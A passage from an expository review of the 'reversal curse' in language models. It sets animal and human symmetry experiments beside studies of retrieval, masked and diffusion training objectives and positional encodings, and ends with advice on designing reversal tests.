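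On this argument, language models mostly lack this ability. Suppose a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle", followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?" Training changes its weights in ways that help it answer this question. The text also answers "Who taught Aristotle?", but storing the fact in a form that would answer that question doesn't improve the model's performance during training. The model may be able to answer such questions in general, and would answer this one correctly if the text were in its prompt. Without the text, it can use only what training led it to store.

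Episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, avoids this problem by bringing back the original experience. The learner can draw the inference when the question comes up, so it doesn't have to guess in advance what it will need to know. The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and others proposed in 1995, holds that the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences while the cortex slowly builds general knowledge from many of them. *Latent learning*, which McClelland co-wrote, adds that the hippocampus may make knowledge more flexible as well as quicker to acquire.

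On this argument, reversal failure is one case of a wider problem, and Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a task that doesn't involve reversal. They generated 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code to the same 40 symbols, and trained a transformer on the codebooks and on messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the book but never in a message. The model could encode these symbols when the codebook was in the prompt. Without the codebook, it got almost none of them right, even though it could recite their entries.

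### Giving a model its training text back

The researchers then gave their models a substitute for episodic memory. Before each training text and each test question, they inserted at least one earlier text with the relevant information, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. They call this oracle retrieval because they chose the relevant text themselves, so the models never had to search for it. They didn't train the models to predict the inserted texts.

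They tried this on the codebooks and on Simple Reversals, the set in which a transformer had failed to reverse 200 facts after training on 19,800 other reversals:

| Condition | Reversals missing from training | Codebook entries never used in a message |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Almost none correct | Almost none correct |
| No retrieval, much more text at each training step | No notable improvement | No notable improvement |
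| Relevant texts retrieved | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Relevant texts retrieved, but no practice within single texts | About 12% | About 6% |
| Only irrelevant texts retrieved | No improvement | Not tested |

The third row is unsurprising, since earlier work had shown that models can reverse a statement in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that, at some level, they are restating the known usefulness of retrieval. The fourth row is more informative. In the normal version of Simple Reversals, one text in eight contained both a fact and its reversal, which gave the model practice at reversing something it had just read. Without those texts, the model still received relevant texts throughout training but learned to make little use of them, so having the original statement available was not enough.

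Retrieval helped less in more complicated tasks. In a simulated maze with 20 objects, an agent was trained to find 15 and only passed the other five. With retrieval, it found those five significantly more often than an agent without retrieval did, but much less often than it found the objects it had trained on. One version of the agent, which learned from rewards, needed thousands of mazes in training. With only 100, it did poorly on the five objects even with retrieval.

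Oracle retrieval also leaves out the hard part of remembering, which is finding the right memory. To recall the occasion on which A led to B, a learner that sees B must get from B to the memory of that occasion, which is already a step backwards. Episodic memory solves this problem only if either item can bring back the whole experience, much as Asch and Ebenholtz thought that either word could bring back a pair. A computer search does this automatically, since searching a collection of texts for "*Abyssal Melodies*" finds the sentence about Hawthorne wherever in the sentence the title appears. The search therefore provides the symmetry that the model's weights lack.

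### Rats with and without a hippocampus

If animals reverse pairs by recalling the original experience, damage to the hippocampus should stop them. Bunsey and Eichenbaum's 1996 experiment with scented sand seems to show this. Rats learned to go from scent A to scent B and from B to C, then from B back to A, and were tested on the reversal from C to B. Rats with a damaged hippocampus spent less time digging in the correct cup than intact rats did.

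However, the test gave food on every trial and had no inconsistent group, so the intact rats may only have learned the answers during the test. This remains possible even though the damaged rats had learned the original pairs just as readily as the intact rats. The hippocampus is supposed to be especially important for learning from one or a few experiences, so damage to it could slow learning in a short test without affecting pairs that the rats practised for longer. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between losing the ability to reverse a pair and losing the ability to learn the reversed pair quickly.

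The transitivity result from the same rats has a clearer interpretation. Eichenbaum (2007) writes in *Comparative Cognition, Hippocampal Function, and Recollection* that intact rats that had learned A to B and B to C strongly preferred C when tested with A, while rats with a damaged hippocampus showed no such preference. A second experiment, in 1997, had the same outcome with a ranking of five scents. Eichenbaum thinks that the hippocampus helps to store and retrieve the earlier experiences, and that parts of the cortex, not the hippocampus, then work out what follows from them. This is almost the same division of labour as in *Latent learning*, where retrieval supplies the text and the model reasons from it.

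Rats also seem able to remember something like an episode. In one experiment Eichenbaum reviews, rats smelled five scents in a row and then had to choose the earlier of two. Rats with a damaged hippocampus could do this only when the two scents were the first and the last, although they still recognised which scents they had smelled. The experiment doesn't show whether the intact rats consciously relived the sequence, and Eichenbaum doesn't try to persuade readers who define recollection that way.

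But a hippocampus can't be enough for symmetry, or most of the animals tested would have passed. Sidman and colleagues' monkeys and baboons had one and didn't reverse their pairs. Perhaps thousands of similar trials leave an animal with a habit and no distinct episode to recall. Or an animal may recall the episode but not know how to use it, like the model that scored 12%. Bunsey and Eichenbaum's rats, unlike the monkeys, had practised reversing one set of pairs before the test. These explanations are guesses from separate experiments. Lampinen and colleagues also note that some forms of latent learning don't seem to depend on the hippocampus.

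### What the fine-tuning test rules out

People can use all of their memory in a symmetry test. In many human studies, the sample was still on the screen when the choices appeared, so participants had something like a model's prompt in front of them. Navarro and Wasserman removed this overlap. But even after the sample has gone, people can remember the trial and reason from it. A fine-tuned model that must answer immediately, without the training text, can't do this, so comparing it with a person means comparing part of one learning system with the whole of another.

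Some people do seem to reason from the pair they remember, judging by the slower responses to reversed statements among Han and McClelland's participants who hadn't formed a ranking. But people also seem to have some direct backward association, because reasoning can't explain why they reversed pairs in Navarro and Wasserman's one-way networks. Reversing a pair there was always a mistake, so they had no reason to do it deliberately.

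The comparison would be fairer if the model had a searchable copy of its training text, or if the people tested could learn facts but not recall learning them. In 2002, Bayley and Squire described how people with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, can gradually acquire factual knowledge without conscious recollection. If someone with this condition learned "A is B" through long repetition and could then name A when given B, this would be strong evidence that slow human learning is less one-directional than a language model's. If they could not, much of the difference between people and fine-tuned models might come from episodic memory.

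### Search and written reasoning in current models

Many AI systems in use in 2026 can search the web or a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then usually answer a reverse question by reading the retrieved text instead of relying on memory. Reversal failure may therefore no longer matter much to someone who asks a chatbot which composer wrote a certain piece, provided the system searches and finds the fact.

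The failure is more likely to matter when nothing prompts a search. Suppose a model has learned that a company's finance director owns a certain supplier, and is later asked to check that supplier's invoice but not who owns the supplier. If the supplier's name doesn't lead the model to recall the director, it has little reason to look for a connection and may approve the invoice without comment. A person who had once read that the director owned the supplier might remember it on seeing the name.

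Written reasoning is a less direct solution than search. It works well for joining two facts, because the model can start from A, write down B and then continue to C, always in the trained direction. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows for simplified models that training on the two steps separately doesn't create a direct link from A to C, which is why writing out the middle step helps. Reversal has no such middle step. A model that starts from B must produce A before it can recall the original statement and check it.

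A model can answer a reverse question by listing candidates, which may be how thinking helped GPT-5 in Calderon and colleagues' test. It would have much more trouble naming an unknown composer whose name it had seen only during fine-tuning, unless it could list the names from that training. A fair test would fine-tune a current reasoning model on invented facts in one direction and allow it thousands of words to think, rather than the few allowed in the test of Qwen-3.5.

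## Do the architecture and the training objective decide the outcome?

Search and written reasoning help a model get around reversal failure without changing what it has stored. Changing the training objective can reduce the failure itself. Models reverse newly learned facts much better when they are trained to fill in the first name in a sentence from the words that follow it. The architecture matters too, since models with the same objective and data can differ greatly. But the evidence so far suggests that a model that reverses facts learns each direction separately rather than storing the facts in a two-way form.

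### Why next-token prediction trains one direction

Imagine a model that is only a table of weights, where w(A→B) is the score it gives to B as the next token after A. It turns these scores into probabilities:

p(B | A) = exp(w(A→B)) ÷ the sum of exp(w(A→C)) over every token C

Training on "A, then B" lowers the loss, −log p(B | A). Each weight moves in the opposite direction to the derivative of the loss:

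| Weight | Derivative of the loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| w(A→B) | −(1 − p(B \| A)) | rises |
| w(A→C), for any other token C | p(C \| A) | falls |
| w(B→A) | 0 | no change |

The reverse weight doesn't appear anywhere in the loss, so training has no reason to change it. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry, and in 2024 they proved that it causes reversal failure in a simplified one-layer transformer. They assumed that each name is a single token and that the weights start at zero. Some pairs appeared in training in both orders and others in only one. For a vocabulary of M tokens, the probabilities for a pair trained only from A to B end up as follows:

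p(B | A, relation) → 1

p(A | B, inverse relation) ≤ 1/M

The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the reverse answer never becomes more probable than a token picked at random. Training on other pairs in both directions doesn't help, because training on C and D changes only the weights that lead out of C and D.

Real networks calculate the scores from shared parameters rather than storing a separate weight for every pair of tokens, so training from A to B could in principle affect the score from B to A. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the reverses of those 60 pairs. The matrix that Ma and colleagues analysed also has no reverse link without identity training.

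These results don't apply to every transformer. The transformers that Wang and Sun trained learned to reverse new pairs when each entity had its own code. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't rule out reversal, although it doesn't encourage it.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss treating both directions alike would create a different problem, because it might teach a model that has read "John is tall" to write "tall is John".

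### Two ways to factor the same probability

Probability theory itself doesn't favour either direction. The probability that A and B occur together can be written in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Suppose 1,000 composers wrote one piece each, and a text is equally likely to be about any of them. Let A be the name of one composer and B the title of that composer's piece. Then P(A) is 1/1000 and P(B | A) is 1, so P(A, B) is 1/1000. Since P(B) is also 1/1000, P(A | B) must be 1. A learner that kept its probabilities consistent would therefore get the reverse fact without separate training. When the composer's name comes first in the text, next-token training rewards only the factorization P(A)P(B | A) and does not check whether the model's answers fit P(B)P(A | B).

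Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, argue that reversal failure is one case of this wider problem. A text of ten tokens can be factored in more than 3.6 million orders, and an ordinary language model trains on one of them. The researchers compared several objectives on made-up pairs of keys and values, each consisting of several tokens. The models trained on all the pairs and on some of the questions in both directions, then answered new questions:

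| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, with every text also written backwards | 100% | 0% |
| Masked training, fixed share of tokens hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Masked training, random share of tokens hidden | 100% | 100% |

Writing the text backwards doesn't help because it also reverses the names, so the model learns to produce "Cruise Tom". Reversing the word order while keeping each name intact solves the task, but someone has to mark where every name begins and ends.

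Hiding a fixed share of tokens is a problem for long names, because the model can usually use part of the name to guess the rest. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, all four tokens of a four-token name are hidden in about one example in 2,000. If the share instead varies evenly between 0 and 100% across examples, the whole name is hidden in one example in five, although the rest of the sentence will often be hidden too.

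The training objective must account for most of the pattern in the table, because Kitouni and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a single architecture with every objective. The models in the table had different architectures, which could otherwise have explained the results.

The advantage shrank on harder material. With biographies of 10,000 fictional people, the random-share model named 68% of them from their birth dates, compared with 0% for next-token prediction, but this took many times as much training as learning the forward direction. On real Wikipedia passages, it answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly, against 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size, and it was worse at forward questions (11% against 14%). After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B, a much larger next-token model, scored 21% on forward questions and 5.2% on reverse ones. Fine-tuning seems to have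 added almost nothing to its reverse score, which was about the same at the start.

### Filling in the source

BERT is the best-known model with masked training. Wu, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, reported that it got about 99% of Berglund and colleagues' reversed facts right, while GPT-3 got almost none. But they acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because BERT only had to classify sentences that already contained the answer, whereas GPT-3 had to write the answer. In their other experiments, BERT tended to accept sentences that repeated familiar names and reject those with new ones, regardless of the logic, so it may have accepted the reversed facts because the names were familiar.

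Coda-Forno and colleagues gave masked models a more demanding test, in which they had to supply the missing name. They also tried the masked fine-tuning described earlier, where a next-token model reads a copy of the fact with a gap in it and then predicts the complete fact. In both cases, the training text also contained other facts in both directions. The last column gives the results when training never hid the source, so that neither kind of model had to work it out from the target:

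| Facts | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Either, with the source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differed in size. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the masked model was a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-3 with 4 billion. BERT also did much better here than the fixed-share model in the previous table, although both were trained with 15% of tokens hidden. BERT's pretraining on ordinary text may have helped.

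A masked model can use the words on both sides of a gap, while a next-token model can use only earlier words. Masked fine-tuning leaves that limit in place in a next-token model, yet it reached 99.5% on Simple Reversals. A model therefore doesn't need the words on both sides to answer reverse questions, but it does need training on predicting A when B is in its context.

Hiding the source in some examples was enough for at least partial success with masked fine-tuning but not with masked training, where only the version that hid both source and target succeeded reliably. In another experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid everything except the target, B, so B appeared in the input of every example but the model never had to predict it. When prompted with "A is …", the order used in training, the model never produced B.

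The model had learned to use B as a clue without learning to give it as an answer. Sidman and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem by making sure that their monkeys had seen every stimulus both as a sample and as a choice. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the same problem could affect chatbots, because developers often train them to predict only the answers in a conversation, not the questions.

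Whether masked training produces symmetry depends on what "direction" means. If it means word order, the model passes the symmetry test, because it was trained only on A before B and tested on B before A. If it means which item is the prompt and which is the response, the model was already trained to give A in response to B, so the test contains nothing new.

### Why practice at filling gaps carries over

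Diffusion language models are a newer kind of masked model that can write text. They start with a row of hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps. Training hides a randomly varying share of the tokens, as in the most successful version in Kitouni and colleagues' experiment. Two examples are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

Filling the gap in "___ is B" trains masked diffusion models to get A from B when B comes after the gap. In the reverse question, "B is ___", B comes before the gap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers an explanation of why the training carries over from one position to the other.

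The explanation concerns a model with one layer. To fill a gap, the model divides its attention among all the tokens in the text. The support that B gives to A as the answer is then:

attention to B × w(B→A)

Training a model to fill the gap in "___ is B" raises w(B→A), the weight that next-token training left unchanged. In most current models, a token's position affects how much attention it gets but not what it contributes once attended to. The reverse question therefore uses the same weight, and the model can fail only if B gets too little attention in its new position.

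How likely this is depends on how the model represents position. With RoPE, the most common method, the attention scores for B before and after the gap are positively correlated. The average correlation is at least 0.337 when B is equally far from the gap in both cases, at distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes a statistical pattern in the attention vectors that may not hold in real models. With another method, ALiBi, distance only adds a constant to the score, so the correlation is exactly 1.

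The researchers tested this with strings such as "dD0" and "d0D", in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital and zeros filled the other places. The model then had to supply the lower-case letter when the capital came first. For strings of ten characters, the scores were:

| Model | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked diffusion, position added to each token's code | 98.3% | 11.5% |
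| Masked diffusion, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked diffusion, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The three diffusion models had the same objective and training data, and differed only in how they represented position. Comparing them gives the clearest sign that architecture matters as well as the objective. ALiBi may still not be the better choice for language models generally, because a model that relies less on position might do worse on tasks where word order is important.

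The theory also doesn't account for meaning. A stronger link from Bob to Alice makes "Alice" a more likely answer to "Who is Bob's parent?", but it could equally make her a more likely answer to "Who is Bob's child?". Masked models seem able to avoid this mistake. Kitouni and colleagues trained one on chains of the form A→B→C, and it never confused the two directions when asked what came before or after B. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained their models on "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then had them complete "glon are more dangerous than …". None of them answered "femp".

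### Diffusion models still fail some reversals

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* also reports results for LLaDA and Dream after fine-tuning on facts in one order:

| Facts | LLaDA, trained order | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, trained order | Dream, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Child to parent | 87.7% | 43.7% | 83.0% | 54.0% |
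| T-REx | 92.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 35.0% |

The next-token models in the same study never got more than 15.9% of the reverse questions right. But both diffusion models did better in the trained order than in reverse on every set of facts. Dream's developers built it from a next-token model, which may be why its reverse scores on T-REx were much lower than LLaDA's.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found larger gaps. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions and answers in the same direction, and tested it with four different questions:

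| Question | Direction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | A to B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | A to B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | B to A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | B to A | 24.9% |

The second question is in the trained direction, but LLaDA did no better on it than on the reverse question with the lowest score. Much of the apparent reversal failure here may therefore be trouble with unfamiliar wording. With facts about companies and their chief executives, direction was clearly the problem. LLaDA scored 84% and 78% on the two forward questions, but less than 1% on each of the reverse ones.

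The two-stage training may explain some of the difference between the studies. LLaDA trained on the statements only three times, with gaps anywhere in the sentence, and then on the questions and answers 50 times. In the second stage, the gaps were only in the answers, so the model was trained to predict B from A but never A from B. This stage resembles the training in which Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the source, but He and colleagues didn't test whether it was responsible for their result.

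They focused on other causes. About 27% of the errors involved broken names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn", because the model fills in pieces of a name at different steps. As a remedy, they hid whole names at once, added training on inverse relations, and included reversed versions of 200 of the facts. These changes raised the reverse scores by at most about three percentage points. If the test included the 200 reversed facts, even this small gain could have come from training directly on them.

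### One memory or two?

A model that answers reverse questions may have a single record of the fact that works in both directions, or it may have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a single record in models that had learned to reverse. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it supplied the missing name, and compared the patterns for a fact and its reverse. If the model had a single record, these two patterns should have been more alike than those for unrelated facts.

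In the masked model, the representation of a fact was about as far from that of its reverse as from that of an unrelated fact. The simple classifier also failed to find a standard "reverse this" operation. From these two results, Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

They acknowledge that the classifier can detect only linear patterns, but their evidence has other limits. The distances were averages over just 20 facts. The two analyses give conflicting results about which kind of training groups facts more closely by subject. The model was also about to answer B in one case and A in the other, so its activity would probably have differed even if both answers came from the same record.

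Experiments that change a stored fact provide more direct evidence. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, altered particular weights in LLaDA and Dream to replace one fact with another, then asked about the new fact in reverse:

| Change to the model | LLaDA, reverse questions | Dream, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| New fact written from A to B | 22.5% | 20.1% |
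| New fact written in both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, using several partly hidden versions of the sentence | 63.2% | 83.6% |

After the change from A to B, LLaDA and Dream both gave the new answer about 95% of the time when asked in that direction. The change had no effect on the reverse questions until the researchers also wrote in the reverse fact. It did help somewhat when the models only had to judge a reversed fact, raising scores by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream. As with multiple choice, producing a name from memory seems to be the harder part.

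This is strong evidence that changing one direction needn't change the other, but writing a fact into a few layers differs from learning it from text. The A-to-B change also hid only B, so the models got no practice at producing A.

Guo and colleagues also traced how LLaDA looks up a fact. The first layer combines the name in the question with the wording of the relation, and the next eight layers use the result to find the answer. When they let names receive information only from the words for the relation, the first layer kept 84% of its effect. The lookup therefore starts from a different combination for "A's parent" than for "whose child is A", which may be why LLaDA did so poorly on the second question.

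Separate storage fits the one-layer theory of diffusion models. In that theory, w(A→B) and w(B→A) are still different weights, and training on "A is B" with gaps in different places strengthens both. A model can therefore pass a test of symmetry by storing a separate link for each direction.

Memory researchers have long disagreed about whether a pair of words forms one link or two, and the brain scans that showed surprise at wrong pairings in both orders would fit either answer. Sidman and Tailby's definition of symmetry applies to people, animals and models in either case, because it concerns what a learner does without further training. But the number of links matters when someone corrects a fact in a model. With two links, the model may give the new answer in one direction and the old one in the other.

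### The same person as subject and as answer

Wang and Sun regard a transformer's two separate representations of Mary Stone as a binding problem. In neuroscience, binding is how a brain combines scattered pieces of information into a single thing. They argue that the lower layers form one representation when she is the subject of a sentence, and the upper layers form the other when she is the answer. The two are unconnected, like a pigeon's functional stimuli for red shown first and red shown second.

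They also propose a second cause, which they call entanglement. Two people with similar names activate some of the same units in the network, so learning about one of them also changes what the model stores about the other. For two people a and b, one training step changes the representation of a by:

−η × ‖α‖² × gₐ − η × (α · β) × g_b

Here η is the step size, α and β are the patterns of activity that the two names produce, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss for each person. The first term is the change that a needs. The second is interference from b, which disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap. In a network with many layers, the interference can build up across layers.

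To test the first idea, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The model predicts the internal representation that its own lower layers would produce on reading a name, rather than the next token of the name. Training rewards it for distinguishing the right representation from those of other names in the same batch. The model's representation of Mary Stone as an answer therefore has to match its representation of Mary Stone as a subject.

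As before, the model practised both directions with one group of entities and only one direction with another. Ordinary transformers had scored 0.0% on the missing direction when the entities had two-part names. With the new design, the mean reciprocal rank (1 would mean that the right answer always came first) was:

| Layers that recognise names | Layers that process facts | Score |
|---|---|---|
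| 1 | 1 | 0.864 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.230 |

The model had no practice with the missing facts, and its training sentences had no gaps. It learned to reverse from other examples, which makes it closer to Rio the sea lion than the masked models are. Scores fell as layers were added, as one would expect if interference builds up. Scores also fell when more entities shared a first or last name, to nearly zero in the deeper models when 20 entities shared each part of a name.

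Making the network wider helped a little. Replacing the wider layers with a memory layer, which can keep the activity for different names almost entirely separate, helped much more with about the same number of parameters. But the memory layer did not help an ordinary next-token transformer, so keeping names separate helps only if the model also connects its two representations of the same person.

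Wang and Sun also used the design for arithmetic, to show what reversal makes possible. Suppose a model has learned that X is 5, that Y is 3, and that X plus Y equals Z. After adding the numbers to get 8, it has to connect this result back to Z, which is a reversal. If it succeeds, it can use the value of Z to work out other values. With thousands of facts stored, the new model solved such problems more often than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the same facts in their prompts. Those were strong models in 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

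The design isn't yet a practical replacement for ordinary language models. The researchers had to know in advance which part of the network would represent each name, and the memory layer relied on every name belonging to exactly one entity. A model for real text would have to link "Mary Stone", "Tom's wife" and "she" when they refer to the same person. Wang and Sun also didn't report testing their model the way Coda-Forno and colleagues tested theirs, so it might still store the two directions separately.

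## How should reversal tests of language models be designed and interpreted?

A language model can answer a reversed question without a link from B to A, or fail to answer it despite having a weak one. Experiments that gave transformers the same task used with animals show how easily a test can fail to distinguish these cases.

### Transformers in matching-to-sample

In *Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents*, Carrillo and Betancort (2024) trained two kinds of transformer, BERT and GPT, on matching-to-sample. The models mastered the trained pairs in all 12 simulations. They passed the tests of untrained relations only when the trained pairs formed a chain (A to B, B to C and so on) and the incorrect options came from the other classes.

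In 2025, Carrillo and colleagues extended this to 18 conditions, with four classes of six stimuli labelled A to F. Each network received one token for the sample and three for the comparisons, and answered with a token for the first, second or third comparison. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The networks were small and were not trained on ordinary text, so the results are better evidence about the architecture than about any chatbot.

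BERT, GPT and a simpler network each went through every condition once, as did the simple program that learned only associations. All of them mastered the trained pairs. But only six of the 72 runs reached 90% on any test of reflexivity, symmetry or transitivity, and three of those six came from the simple program. These are some of the more revealing scores:

| Training | Learner | Reflexivity | Symmetry | Transitivity |
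|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, many wrong choices | BERT | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Chain, many wrong choices | Simple program | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Every stimulus to A, many wrong choices | Simple program | 93% | 23% | 100% |
| Every stimulus to A, usual wrong choices | GPT | 4% | 82% | 4% |

### Passing by exclusion

A matching trial can teach a learner which comparison to choose (select control) and which ones to avoid (reject control). With the usual wrong choices, a learner trained to choose B1 after A1 also learns to avoid B2, B3 and B4. With many wrong choices, it learns to avoid every member of the other three classes after A1.

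The simple program stores a number for each combination of sample and comparison. The number starts at about 0.5, rises to 1 if the choice earns a reward and falls to 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the program has been trained on the chain with many wrong choices, and a symmetry trial shows B1 with A1, A2 and A3. While learning to choose C1 after B1, the program also learned to avoid A2 and A3. Its number for A1 after B1 is still about 0.5, the highest of the three, so it correctly chooses A1 without having learned any link from B1 to A1.

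This explanation also predicts the failures. F was never a sample in the chain, so the program has to guess when F comes first. It should therefore get four of the five reversals right and guess the fifth, for an expected score of 87%. A few lucky guesses would be enough to reach the actual score of 95%. When every stimulus led to A, A was never a sample, and the program's symmetry score was no better than chance. When A was the only sample, no learner reached 70% on any test.

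The networks also did badly when dummy stimuli replaced the wrong choices, which left them with nothing useful to avoid. Unlike the networks, adults learn about equally well whether A is the only sample or the only answer. But nobody seems to have tested people in all 18 conditions, and a single run of each network is weak evidence.

GPT's 82% on symmetry is harder to explain, because the simple program could only guess in that condition. GPT's other two scores were far below chance, so it was systematically choosing wrong answers. Carrigan and Sidman predicted this pattern in 1992 for learners that rely on rejection. If such a learner rejects B2 when shown A1, and rejection works in both directions, it also rejects A1 when shown B2. Combining the two relations makes it reject A1 when shown A1. It would therefore fail reflexivity and the simplest transitivity tests but pass symmetry. GPT's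 scores fit this prediction, though they come from one run.

Many earlier simulations had a more basic flaw. Each stimulus had a fixed place in the network's input, so a trained trial and its reversal gave the network the same input, and any network that had learned the pair was certain to pass the symmetry test.

### Relations stated in the prompt

Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, built a much larger test from relational frame theory. It has 13,640 problems, nearly all about nonwords, such as "COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM. Is COR the same as LOM?" The model answers yes or no, so chance is 50%. Problems with a single premise test reversal, and those with more also require the model to combine relations. The results for five kinds of relation were:

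| Relation | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same, opposite | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| More, less | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Before, after | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Contains, part of | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |

The two GPT OSS models are reasoning models. The Llama models' low scores came from the longer problems. On sameness, difference and opposition, their scores fell from the maximum to chance as the number of premises rose to five.

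Raemaekers and colleagues conclude that language models can now relate arbitrary stimuli, an ability psychologists had thought was unique to humans. Their test put every premise in the prompt, so the conclusion may hold for relations a model has just read. The test did not measure whether models can reverse facts learned in training, which they often fail to do.

Direction can matter even in the prompt. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to make several successive lookups in a table. It did this almost perfectly when the table spelled out the inverse relation, but made little progress when it had to search the original table from right to left. The paper adds that this result supports no claim about the reversal curse, for the same reason.

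### Rules from the animal and human experiments

Researchers should confirm that a model has learned the forward facts before testing the reverse, as Sidman and Tailby did with children. They should also record how well the model knows each fact and check whether it reverses the best-known ones more often, because most of the baboons' reverse effect came from the pair they had learned better.

The reversed answer also has to follow from the fact. Chartier and Fagot, in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, give the example of strong winds that uproot trees. Someone who has seen this doesn't expect strong winds to follow an uprooted tree. In Simple Reversals, Lampinen and colleagues avoided the problem by turning "dax are fiercer than fep" into "fep are meeker than dax". Raemaekers, De Houwer and Finn (2026), in *Open-Source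 Tools for Studying Relational Reasoning*, describe software that stores the reverse of each relation in a table and uses that table to generate matching tasks and verbal problems. Researchers still need to use other facts, with the names in their trained order, to check that the model knows "meeker" is the inverse of "fiercer".

Training can include the reverse direction by accident, as it did for Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz's infants. This can also happen with language models, because training programs often join short documents into one long sequence to save computing time. If two copies of the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne are adjacent, the model gets practice at predicting his name just after "*Abyssal Melodies*". Researchers can prevent this by stopping the model from using text in one document to predict text in the next. They should also pair names and titles at random, so that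 earlier training doesn't help the model guess the answer. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* reports that models do better on relations that agree with what they learned earlier.

The accuracy of Iversen, Sidman and Carrigan's monkeys fell to chance when the sample moved to another key, although nothing had been reversed. Unfamiliar wording may have the same effect on a language model. LLaDA, for example, did as badly on an oddly worded forward question as on a reverse one. A test therefore needs forward questions that are as unfamiliar as the reverse questions. If the model is trained on facts that run from composer to title, it should also have seen the composers as answers in unrelated facts and the titles as the starting point of others. Frank's pigeons had similar preparation, since they saw their pictures in both positions without practising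 the reversal.

Testing the same facts with both a written answer and a choice between answers would show how much of the gap comes from the answer format. Lampinen and colleagues tested choice without showing the model the options, by comparing the probability of the right name with the probabilities of three wrong ones. The wrong names must be ones the model was trained to produce as often as the right one.

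Finally, the test should include some relations that do not reverse. People given Navarro and Wasserman's one-way networks made extra mistakes because they had formed reverse associations, which a test of only reversible facts would have counted as successes. A researcher could add statements such as "Femp reports to Glon" and ask who Glon reports to. A model that often answers "Femp" has linked the two names without retaining who reports to whom.

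### Relearning speed in language models

When the baboons' pairs were first reversed, only the pair they had learned better showed a strong effect, and their average score across both pairs was close to chance. But they learned the true reversals with only slightly more than half the practice they needed for the mismatched ones. Psychologists have used relearning to detect hidden memories since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments in 1885, and a few researchers now use it on language models.

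Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". In one control version, Myrorak and zoridium appeared in separate facts. In another, the model learned the wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all the versions on a stream of about 3,000 new facts and, once the model had partly forgotten the original facts, taught those facts again.

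The model took about four updates to learn a new fact. Relearning a fact it had learned before took about 0.7 fewer updates than in the control, a saving of roughly 18%. Learning the wrong element first gave no advantage, so the saving probably didn't come from practice at answering questions about Myrorak. The model was still biased towards the right answer when relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

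*Lost but not erased* (2026) applied the same idea to speech models, counting the training steps the models needed to relearn a forgotten language. Neither study tested reversal. Zhou always retaught a fact in the direction the model had first learned it. No published study seems to have measured how fast a language model learns the reverse of a fact it already knows, although this would need only a small change to Zhou's method.

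### A test with 200 invented facts

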